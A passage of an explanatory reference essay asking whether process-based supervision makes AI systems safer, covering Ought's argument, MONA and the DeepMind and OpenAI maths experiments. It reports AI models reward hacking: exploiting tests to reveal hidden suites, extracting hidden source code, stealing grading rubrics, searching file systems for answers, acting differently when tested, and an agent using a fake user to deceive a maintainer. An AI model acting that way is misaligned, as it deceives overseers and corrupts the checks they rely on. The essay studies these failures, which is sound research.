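# Does process-based supervision make AI systems safer, or only more accurate?

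## What is process-based supervision, and what would count as safety?

Process-based supervision trains an AI system by judging the individual steps it takes, much as a teacher marks the working in a maths exercise. Outcome-based supervision, the more familiar approach, judges the final result, such as whether an answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The safety argument for judging steps owes much to *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 post by the research group Ought, which argues that a system has no outcome measure to game if developers don't train it on outcomes. But the best-known experiments measured how well language models solve mathematics problems, and making fewer mathematical errors is not obviously the same as being safer.

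### Rewards, and how models game them

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Developers then usually adjust the model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure returns a number called the *reward*, and the training algorithm makes behaviour that scored highly more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because they treat it as a rule for choosing the next action given the situation so far. An action might be writing the next line of working in a maths problem, or running a command or editing a file in software work. The reasoning a language model writes before its answer is its *chain of thought*.

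Developers want work that is truthful, useful and safe, but nobody knows how to measure those qualities directly, so they reward something they can measure, such as a human rating or a passing test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects the gap between the two to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people make it a target. Early in training, a high score usually goes with good work. Under heavier training, the model moves into kinds of output that the scorer scores inaccurately, and a high score is no longer a reliable sign of quality. The result is *reward hacking*, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines as getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it.

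A test from June 2026 suggests how much this can matter. METR (2026), an outside evaluator of AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same test set-up. On one task the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a hidden test suite. On another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours when the cheating attempts were counted as failures, and above 270 hours when they were counted as successes. METR regarded neither figure as a robust measurement, but a scorer that looked only at results would have produced something close to the larger one.

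Those scores were not strictly rewards, because the model had finished training and passing METR's tasks did not change it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) makes this point in a footnote and treats cheating on tests as evidence of what a model learned in training, which is a reasonable inference. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier models hard coding problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for them, first in the project's version history and in some cases across the whole file system. Gui's explanation is that the models learned this shortcut in training environments where answers did leak.

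This problem is not limited to one developer. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked by testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute attempted to cheat. The rates now differ widely. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in results the safety firm Gray Swan published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its task in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The 0.8% rate may mean the problem is nearly solved, but METR had warned in June that if later models misbehaved much less, one possible reason would be that they had learned to evade detection.

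### Judging the answer and judging the working

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. In one of their problems, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The solution takes two steps: 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day, then 6 × 2 = 12 masks over two days.

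One model, trained only on whether its final answers were right, got the first step of a problem right. In the second step, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and so multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12.

Outcome-based supervision gives this solution full marks, because 12 matches 12. Process-based supervision rewards the first step and withholds the reward from the second.

Answer keys aren't always available, and having people mark every line a model writes during training would be too expensive, so researchers often train a second model to do the scoring. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns from labels that record whether the final answer was correct. A *process reward model* (PRM) learns from labels for the individual steps. For their PRM, Uesato and colleagues had people mark the first major mistake in each solution and counted every line from that point on as incorrect. The table applies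 these rules to the face-mask solution and two invented ones.

| Solution | Reward for the final answer | Labels for training an ORM | Labels for training a PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 a day; two days, so 6 × 2 = 12 | Yes | Both steps correct | Both steps correct |
| 3 × 2 = 6 a day; "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | Yes | Both steps correct | First correct, second incorrect |
| 3 × 2 = 6 a day; two days, so 6 × 2 = 14 | No | Both steps incorrect | First correct, second incorrect |

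The ORM labels do an injustice in each of the last two rows. They pass a nonsensical step because the answer happened to be right, and they fail a perfectly good opening step because of a later slip in multiplication. (These are the labels that go into training. How a trained ORM scores a new solution is a separate, empirical matter.)

Both kinds of reward model produce a score after every step. The ORM's score estimates the chance that the solution will end in the right answer, while the PRM's estimates the chance that the working so far is sound. So step-by-step scores don't establish that anyone supervised the process, which depends on where the labels came from. Written reasoning doesn't establish it either, because every model in the study wrote out its working, including those that learned from final answers alone.

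Uesato and colleagues point out that the choice between rewarding outcomes and rewarding steps arises for any sequence of actions, not only for the lines of reasoning in a math word problem. For example, a developer can reward an assistant for the satisfaction score a customer gives at the end of the month, or for each thing it did along the way.

### Three methods that share the name

The phrase "process-based supervision" covers at least three methods, and much of the confusion about its safety comes from running them together.

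Ought described process-based supervision as a way of building systems in which the designer splits a long task into small subtasks, each with a role that people understand, and trains the system on each one separately. This kind of splitting is called *factored cognition*. Ought's example is a review of the medical literature on iron supplements. One part of the system clarifies the question, another searches for papers, others check whether each study was a randomised trial and how serious its risk of bias is, and a last part combines the studies that pass. People can demonstrate or correct each step without knowing whether the final conclusion about iron is right.

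Step scoring with a process reward model (PRM) is much less ambitious. A single large network writes the whole solution, and the PRM grades only the written text, line by line. Nobody needs to divide up the task beforehand or know what happens inside the network between lines.

In *foresight approval*, an overseer judges an action before seeing its consequences. Ought's post describes an early version, an AI business adviser. An outcome-based adviser would learn from the returns on its decisions, while a process-based one would imitate decisions that looked good to a human supervisor beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues developed a similar training method called MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Its reward includes the overseer's advance estimate of how useful an action will be. The overseer can be a person, a model or a research project, as long as the approval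 doesn't depend on the action's actual consequences.

MONA also changes how training hands out credit. Write r₁ for the reward at the first step, r₂ for the reward at the second, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first action with

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. An early action therefore gets credit for whatever it makes possible afterwards. *Myopic optimisation* sets γ to zero, so that the first action gets r₁ and nothing more. In MONA, r₁ is the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, and any planning for the future has to enter through that approval.

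A system can have one of these features without the others. If the training algorithm adds up a PRM's scores over the whole solution, every step has its own reward, but early steps also collect credit for what comes later. Suppose one opening line scores only 0.2 but leads the model into two bland lines worth 0.9 each, while a better opening scores 0.8 and leads to a single line, worth 0.9, that finishes the problem. With γ at 1, the poor opening earns a credit of 2.0 and the better one 1.7, so training favours the poor opening. Under myopic optimisation, the credits would be 0.2 and 0.8. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning (2026)*, a survey, describes this as a structural bias of summing, because a few high-scoring steps can make up for a wrong one. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model trained on summed PRM scores learned to write only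 "thinking" steps, which the PRM scored highly, and never solved the problem.

That problem comes from how the PRM is used. Uesato and colleagues treated each step as its own episode. The model proposed 96 candidates for the next line, they kept the one with the highest PRM score, and the solution continued from there. Two developers could both truthfully say that they train with a PRM but differ on whether they treat each step as its own episode, which determines whether training rewards planning ahead.

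The other features can also occur without one another. MuZero, a game-playing system that Ought discusses, has separate networks for representing the position, predicting what a move will do, and evaluating the result. Even with this division, a person may not be able to interpret the part that looks like a model of the world, because training adjusts all the networks together to maximise expected reward. Foresight approval doesn't require written reasoning. For example, one of the test environments in the MONA paper is a simple grid in which the agent pushes blocks around.

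### Four things "safer" could mean

In the simplest sense, a safer system gives *fewer wrong answers*. Researchers measure this as final-answer error, the share of problems on which the final answer is wrong. Reducing this error matters a great deal to anyone who relies on the answers, but every developer already wants to reduce it, and outcome-based supervision directly trains systems to do so.

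*Sounder written reasoning* is measured by trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which the written working contains at least one wrong step. The face-mask solution succeeds on the first measure but fails on this one. Uesato and colleagues separated the two for safety reasons, because a simple check catches a wrong answer but misses bad reasoning behind a right one. They also caution that the written steps do not necessarily represent the computation inside the network, so error-free working is weaker evidence about the model than it looks.

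In another sense, a system is safer if training gives it *no incentive to tamper or to plan a reward hack*. Tampering means corrupting the sensors, people or procedures that produce the reward. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant that developers train to maximise users' total satisfaction. It could get more reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the reward instead comes from evaluating each action by itself, the assistant may still change what users want, but the change itself brings no reward.

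Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are needed together to get the high return, and none of them is enough on its own. For example, a coding model might first write very easy tests and then write code that passes only those tests. MONA removes the incentive to set up such a plan, but it doesn't prevent single-step hacks. An answer that flatters the user can still win immediate approval.

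We can learn little about incentives of this kind from low error rates. School maths problems give a model no chance to block a camera or manipulate a customer, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset was too limited for studying certain safety problems. The two aims can also conflict. Farquhar and colleagues expect that MONA may reduce performance somewhat, because it also keeps a model from learning excellent strategies that no overseer understands.

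Finally, safety could mean that a system has *no dangerous goals*. Any goals a model has belong to the trained model, whereas incentives belong to the training procedure. A model might learn a goal that fits every reward it received but differs from the intended one in new situations, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. Wang and colleagues list that term among the near-synonyms of reward hacking, but the distinction is useful because a goal can generalise badly even when the reward was right in every case that came up in training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes the encouragement reinforcement learning gives to multi-step hacks, but that a model could still pursue them for some other reason.

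That makes three methods and four kinds of safety, and the rest of this reference asks which method delivers which.

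## Why did Ought expect supervised steps to be safe?

Ought's argument grew out of a December 2014 proposal by Paul Christiano, who later led alignment work at OpenAI. He suggested building *approval-directed agents*, machines that choose whichever action their owner would approve of most. Most people who worried about AI risk at the time assumed that advanced machines would pursue goals, and asked how to give them acceptable ones.

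### Approving actions instead of results

Christiano's example has a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed chess program plays the moves most likely to win, including moves its owner would never understand, whereas Arthur plays moves that look good to both Arthur and Hugh. Christiano accepted that the weaker player of the two would therefore limit the quality of the game.

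Hugh has to weigh the consequences of each action in advance, using his own judgement, and include the result in his ratings. Suppose a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and Arthur thinks Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Suppose instead that Hugh gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a fatal one and 0.995 to a detour in either case. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour now has 0.995, so Arthur takes the detour.

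Christiano thought that rating an agent's actions would be safer mainly because mistakes would do less damage. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, since its designers would otherwise correct it. But if an agent acts on a person's ratings, and that person is apathetic and rates carelessly, the agent does careless work, which the person will probably notice.

Christiano also saw that Arthur might pursue goals internally as a means of predicting Hugh's ratings, or might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he doesn't understand them. He hoped that Arthur could base its internal decisions on approval too, so that it wouldn't look for Hugh's errors. He also proposed starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and strengthening both together.

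One way to strengthen an overseer is to add helpers who each work on a small piece of the question. This works only if hard questions can be broken into pieces that someone can answer without seeing the whole. Ought set out to learn when this is possible. It called this research factored cognition and at first used people instead of machines.

### Checking an argument one step at a time

In an experiment that Ought published in January 2020, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or at least 90% confident that it was false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if they believed it was false, using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undercut each step. Participants saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely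 it was to hold. If participants, taken together, rejected any step, the claim counted as false.

The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 individual judgements. Participants classified 55% of claims correctly when they saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw one layer of evidence, and 69% with two layers. Calling every claim false would have scored 51%.

These numbers overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data, and separately for each depth. Three other reasonable rules gave 67%, 59% and 55% for the two-layer arguments. Participants disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method brittle. It also cautioned that the results don't show whether two layers are better than one.

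The mistakes are more informative than the averages. Under one of the rules, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that its politics excited him. He was in fact excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations from the review, and so could not point out the gap in the argument.

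This test measured accuracy, but it came closer to testing safety than most later work did, because about half the arguments were for false claims. An overseer would face the same difficulty if a capable system argued for a bad action. The rule Ought tuned to avoid false positives accepted only 1 of the 25 false claims, which is encouraging, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. An overseer that strict would be safe to rely on but would block more than half of the good work.

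### "Safety by construction"

In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for process-based supervision of machine learning systems in a post for Ought. They start with cases where people trust a result before seeing it. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

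Their worked example is the review of research on iron supplements. Step by step, it runs roughly as follows, with invented details to make it concrete:

1. Clarify the question. "Does iron help?" might become "Do iron tablets reduce tiredness in women who are not anaemic?"
2. Search for papers. Suppose the search finds 40.
3. Ask of each paper whether it addresses the question in similar people, whether it is a randomised trial or an analysis of several such trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptably low. That makes 120 small judgements.
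4. Discard every paper that fails any of these checks.
5. If any papers remain, combine them into an answer that explains the evidence.
6. If none remain, relax the question, perhaps to include men, and search again.

A supervisor can read a paragraph or two of paper 17 to check whether its participants were randomised, without knowing whether iron works. Stuhlmüller and Byun think this makes supervising steps more useful as well as safer. Nobody can collect enough outcomes to train a system to forecast the next thirty years or make decisions about government policy.

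Their safety argument comes under the heading "Supervising process is safety by construction". In outline it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Outcome measures are proxies for what people want.
2. A strong enough optimiser will corrupt a proxy when that is easier than doing the task.
3. People can judge steps without looking at outcomes.
4. People can understand the role of each component.
5. Therefore, a system that people build and train in this way has no pressure on it to corrupt outcome measures.

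Most outcome measures are proxies for the real goal. User ratings and passing tests are the usual examples, as Rogero notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). There are exceptions; for example, winning is the actual goal of a program that plays Go. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks where success is hard to define, which are also the tasks Ought most wanted AI to help with.

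In 2022, the claim that strong optimisers corrupt proxies was still a prediction, and Stuhlmüller and Byun said that AI systems were not yet good at gaming metrics. AI systems have since become good at it. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the full version of Rogero's report, METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at one early set of coding tasks. It tried various elaborate ways to steal the grading rubric.

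The damage may also spread beyond the task. Zvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* quotes the abstract of an Anthropic paper in which researchers gave a model knowledge of reward hacks and then trained it on real coding environments. The model learned to hack, and it also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious actors. Still, developers have mostly seen models attack tests and graders, whereas Ought predicted that systems would eventually compromise sensors and corrupt institutions if this raised their scores. The recent cases make that prediction more believable but don't establish it, and the low rates of gaming in some of the newest models suggest that developers can at least suppress it.

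People can judge many steps without looking at outcomes, including every check in the iron review. Christiano described the hard case on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see whether it works, which amounts to supervising the outcome. Or the overseer can refuse, and give up a large range of things the AI could have done.

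Factored cognition is supposed to help by splitting the physics into pieces that people can follow, but the film-review experiment gives only weak support for that. Another difficulty is that people's standards for a good step come partly from past outcomes. Medical researchers trust randomised trials in part because they have seen weaker designs mislead them. Thirty-year forecasting has much less of a track record, so it is harder to know which steps deserve approval.

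**Can people understand the role of each component?** People know what job they gave each component, but they may not understand how it does that job. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training adjusts every layer to make the whole network work well. Splitting up the task replaces one large black box with smaller ones that exchange readable messages. They expect the smaller ones to be less dangerous, since a component with little computation and memory has less room for knowledge hidden from its overseers. This argument is weaker if each component is a frontier model, which has all its knowledge available for even the smallest subtask.

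Ivan Vendrov, commenting under the post, doubted that understandable parts would make a complicated system easier to reason about. If he knew that a machine learning system had been optimised for a particular outcome in a particular environment, he thought he could probably predict its behaviour and failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. Both could fail badly on inputs chosen by an attacker, but testers could probably generate such inputs automatically for the learned system and guard against them. He concluded that people might do better to use their limited supervision to specify the outcome more carefully.

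This is a good objection to the idea that a system is safe because each part makes sense on its own. In a large program, sensible functions can combine into a baffling whole. Vendrov's confidence about learned systems is less convincing. Knowing that a model learned to code by passing tests lets us predict that it may game the tests, but not that it will do so by extracting hidden source code. Another commenter made the related point that if we have no insight into the process, a system that does well on its training tasks may behave badly in situations unlike them.

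**Does the conclusion follow?** If all four premises hold, training doesn't reward the iron system for corrupting a measure of its final answers. But a supervisor's opinion of a step is also a proxy measure. A search component that learns from approval could learn to list papers that only look relevant, and the AI company DeepSeek later reported this kind of gaming with process reward models. If an action can influence the person who is about to rate it, training could even reward the component for tampering with the rating. The argument also leaves open what goals a model ends up with, because it concerns only what training rewards. Steven Byrnes raised this objection to Holden Karnofsky's later version of the argument.

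The part of the argument that holds up is narrower than "safety by construction". If people reward each component only for its own job, no component can earn more reward by doing that job worse to bring about a benefit elsewhere. Stuhlmüller and Byun are also more cautious in their text than in their heading. They write that a system of understood components "may be able to avoid" this failure, and that process-based methods help at the margin even when some outcome-based optimisation remains.

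### What Ought measured when it built the system

All of this assumes that useful tasks can be split into steps without losing too much performance. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought tested this assumption on Elicit, its AI research assistant. A developer starts with a simple way of splitting a task and tries it on papers for which the team already has correct answers. When an answer is wrong, the developer uses a record of the intermediate steps to find the one that failed and changes it, perhaps by splitting it further, then repeats the process.

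The team tried three tasks. The first was to find out whether a medical trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. The second was to list a paper's experiments and their *arms* (the groups that received different treatments), and to report how well the participants in each arm stuck to the treatment. The third was to answer questions from QASPER, a public dataset of questions about research papers on language processing. For the baseline, one model ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered from the top paragraph alone.

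| Task | Test items | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy after decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| List the experiments | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| List the trial arms | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Report adherence in each arm | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions from QASPER | 100 | 38% | 69% |

These gains are large, and the QASPER result is encouraging because it came from reusing the method that had worked best on medical trials. But the baseline was easy to beat on some tasks. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the first row of the table, though only 10% at describing the placebo.

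Much of the improvement came from giving the model the right passages. On the adherence task, the baseline wrongly answered 51 times that a paper didn't mention adherence, each time because the ranking step had picked the wrong paragraph. text-davinci-002 could handle only 4,096 tokens at once, or roughly 3,000 words, including its answer. Later models can read a whole paper at once, so developers have less reason to split these tasks for accuracy.

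Answering every part of a question correctly doesn't guarantee a correct answer to the whole. Reppert and colleagues cite work by Press and colleagues on questions that combine several smaller ones. Even when language models got all the smaller questions right, they got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time.

The placebo task shows both the promise and the limits of readable steps. The developers wrote one branch of the system to copy their own reasoning by identifying the arms of the trial and then asking whether any looked like a placebo. The branch seemed sensible, and the purpose of each part was easy to explain, but the records showed that it contributed almost nothing. Whenever it found a likely placebo arm, a later check decided that participants might have been able to tell which arm they were in, and the branch answered "unclear". Nearly all the improvement came from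 a cruder branch that asked the same question of every paragraph and pooled the answers. The developers could discover this because the steps were readable, but the first branch had failed to do its job even though its purpose was clear.

Decomposition can also ensure that a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but nobody can be sure that the answer depended on it. A developer who decomposes the task can pass the written reasoning to a second call to the model and withhold any other information from which that call could solve the problem directly.

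The figures in the table are all rates of correct answers, though, so none of them measures safety. No component had a chance to corrupt a grader or manipulate a user. To test Ought's safety argument, researchers would have to train similar systems on steps and on outcomes, give both an opportunity to cheat, and see which cheated.

The workflow still relies partly on outcome-based selection, because the team used the correct answers to decide which steps to change. With a person reading and approving each change, the system is probably under little pressure to exploit errors in the answer key. But Reppert and colleagues hope that language models will eventually split up the tasks, analyse the errors and redesign the steps. If those models select redesigns by the accuracy of the final answers, they will again be optimising for an outcome measure, and people will have to check that the steps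 still do what they appear to do.

### The race between the two approaches

In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun thought that process-based systems were ahead, because most software used little machine learning and used it for small jobs such as ranking search results. But they also described a strong incentive to train systems end to end. Suppose a company measures how much users like the iron system's final answers, then adjusts all the system's components together to raise that number. The number will nearly always go up, which is why they admit that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any single metric. But the search component may now favour papers that lead to agreeable summaries, and people can no longer judge it by whether it finds relevant papers. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end training had already replaced more structured systems.

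The post suggests that process-based systems might last because an advanced system could include an evaluator that reviews every proposed change. The evaluator would reject changes that left a component without a clear role of its own, even if they improved the results. Vendrov agreed that such a rule would work, but asked why the people maintaining the system would add it when they were under strong pressure to improve the outcome metric. He thought cost was a better hope. For example, the maker of a robot arm might combine a general-purpose vision network with a general-purpose movement network because many other products share the expense of training them.

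The commenter who warned about unfamiliar situations was answering this objection. Maintainers have a selfish reason to care about process, because they don't want their product to fail outside its training conditions. But that incentive competes with the immediate reward of a better score. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought the forces keeping a system process-based were much weaker than those pulling it towards outcomes. By January 2023, Reppert and colleagues expected outcome-based training to "crush" process supervision on performance unless someone built better infrastructure for supervising process.

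The leading laboratories have done more or less what Vendrov advised, which was to put the effort into specifying outcomes. The LessWrong essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes* describes the big difference between OpenAI's Sol and its predecessors as more reinforcement learning on results that a program can check, across more kinds of task, though this is partly second-hand information. Developers also seem to routinely use models to grade work against rubrics written by models. This approach has produced models that are very capable software engineers, but it has also produced the cheating that METR found in Sol.

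Stuhlmüller and Byun thought the world would probably be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome-based optimisation, by the time AI transformed the economy. Frontier models don't fit that description. They also hoped that trouble with early advanced systems would persuade people to switch to process-based methods for the most important uses, if researchers had made those methods good enough by then.

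Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, which he put at something like a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), part of the worry is that training rewards models for getting a high score instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, and when a human maintainer stood in its way, it used a fake user to argue that the code was reasonable.

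A grader who looked only at whether the agent completed its challenge could have missed all of this. Someone who had to approve each action beforehand would have had a good chance of stopping the agent, since creating a fake user to deceive a maintainer looks bad whatever it leads to. Ought's argument is most convincing in cases like this. It is less clear how much approval would help if each of a system's actions looked harmless on its own.

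The lectures also weaken Vendrov's case for relying on tests. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano saying that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. Testers can generate any number of difficult inputs, but they learn less from the results if the system recognises the test. Christiano doesn't expect better grading to be enough either. Patel (2026) writes in *Paul Christiano*, a summary of their interview that month, that fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

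## What did the mathematics experiments show?

Seven months after Ought published its argument, researchers at DeepMind tested the two kinds of supervision on word problems for schoolchildren. In May 2023, OpenAI tested them on harder problems with many more human labels, and described process-based supervision as safer and more effective for mathematics. Maths problems give models no chance to tamper, so the only evidence about safety in the two studies is the quality of the models' written reasoning.

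### DeepMind's comparison

Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with whole-number answers. For the outcome-based version, they showed the model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They kept every solution that reached the right answer, regardless of the reasoning, and trained the model on those solutions. They ran five rounds of this and kept the best model.

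For the process-based version, they trained the same model to imitate the solutions people had written for the dataset, without scoring the model's own steps. Imitation counts as process-based here because the model learns from the whole working, not only the final number. It requires people to write hundreds of tokens for each problem, compared with one to four for an answer alone.

In the test, each model wrote 96 solutions to every problem, and its most common answer was counted as its final answer. The outcome-based model got 23.5% of final answers wrong and the process-based model 22.3%, so their accuracy was similar. Human raters then read the working for 200 correctly answered problems from each model and found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-based model's solutions and 11.4% of the process-based model's.

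Out of 1,000 problems, that would mean about 235 wrong answers from one model and 223 from the other. The outcome-based model would also produce about 151 right answers with faulty working, compared with about 89 for the process-based model. Checking against an answer key would catch the wrong answers but not the faulty working.

The trace error rates are much less precise than they look. Two raters read each solution, and the outcome-based model's 19.8% is an average. Its rate is 7.9% if a solution counts as faulty only when both raters object, and 31.7% if one objection is enough. For the process-based model, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%. The raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but they would often have agreed by chance because most solutions were fine. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.34. The difference between the models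 is probably real, because the outcome-based model did worse on both the strict and lenient counts, but its exact size is uncertain.

The raters also counted very different kinds of mistakes. Uesato and colleagues picked the face-mask solution, with its "2 days in a day", because it was bad. They also printed five trace errors chosen at random. In one, the model had to work out how much water a leaking boat took on. It confused litres per foot with litres per second, calculated that the boat had taken on 1.6 litres, and then gave the correct final answer of 16. In another, the rater objected only to a blank line, and Uesato and colleagues would have passed the solution.

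### Good steps learned from final answers

The next experiments added reward models. For the PRM, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which produced 9,856 step labels. A major mistake was a step that stated something false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Only 21 of 91 applicants for this work passed the qualifying test. Because 1,560 solutions are not many, Uesato and colleagues started from the finished ORM and adjusted it with the step labels, rather than training the PRM from scratch.

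Researchers can use a reward model to choose among the 96 solutions at test time, called *reranking*, or to supply the reward in further training. The table gives the main results, with the strict and lenient counts in brackets.

| What the model learned from | What chose the solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
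| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Its own solutions with right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Its own solutions that the ORM scored highest | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions, then those the ORM scored highest | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
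| Human solutions, then steps the PRM scored highest | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The cleanest test of human step labels compares how well the two reward models score solutions from the model that imitated human solutions. Trace error was 11.4% without a reward model, 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM, and the ranges for the last two almost coincide. Nearly all of the improvement came from using a reward model at all, with or without step labels.

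This is surprising because the ORM was trained only on labels from final answers. Uesato and colleagues found that its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The likely reason is that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer internally and checking whether the solution will reach it. The trace errors support this explanation because they cover only solutions that reached the right answer, so a reward model that checked only answers could not have lowered them.

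Uesato and colleagues then used the ORM's accidental skill in reinforcement learning, starting with the model that had never trained on human-written solutions. In each round, they trained it on the solution to each problem that the ORM scored highest. Previously, they had used every solution with a correct answer. Trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, without anyone labelling individual steps.

Uesato and colleagues conclude that a model learns sound reasoning only from feedback on its steps, or from a reward model that imitates such feedback. This is a fair summary, but it supports human step labels less than people sometimes assume. The lowest trace error, 3.4%, came from a model that imitated human solutions and then trained against the ORM. Training against the PRM gave 3.8%, but the study had too few labels to show how good a PRM might become.

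### OpenAI's 800,000 labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tried the same comparison with about 80 times as many step labels. They used models based on GPT-4 and the MATH dataset, which is much harder than GSM8K. Human labellers read solutions line by line and marked each line positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for lines that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. They could see the correct final answer but not a model solution, and they stopped at the first negative line. OpenAI publicly released the resulting dataset, PRM800K, which has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

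To avoid paying people to find obvious mistakes, Lightman and colleagues mostly gave the labellers solutions that their best PRM so far had scored highly but that reached a wrong answer. The PRM must have been wrong about at least one step in each of these, so the labels corrected errors it was making. In smaller experiments, each label on a solution chosen this way was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

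The trained PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct. Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities. A solution with steps at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 scores about 0.38, while one with three steps at 0.90 scores about 0.73, so a single doubtful step can lower the score a lot. The rule also slightly penalises longer solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 score about 0.82, and twenty score about 0.67. Using the lowest step probability as the score worked almost as well.

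Lightman and colleagues tested reward models by *best-of-N selection*. A fixed model, the generator, writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and a program checks that solution's final answer. In the version they published in 2024, they give results for 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The process-supervised reward model (PRM) picked a solution with the right answer on 78.2% of problems, and the outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) did so on 72.4%. Majority voting was right on 69.6%. The PRM's lead over the ORM grew as N increased.

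This comparison was not quite fair. The ORM had learned from a separate set of solutions, roughly ten times as many, while the PRM's solutions had been selected because they were hard to judge. Lightman and colleagues couldn't afford to have people repeat the labelling under controlled conditions, so they used their large PRM as a substitute for the labellers. They took solutions from a much smaller generator and trained small reward models on three kinds of label for the same solutions:

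- the large PRM's verdict on each step, up to the first one it rejected
- a single verdict on the whole solution, positive if the large PRM accepted every step
- a single verdict based on whether the final answer was right.

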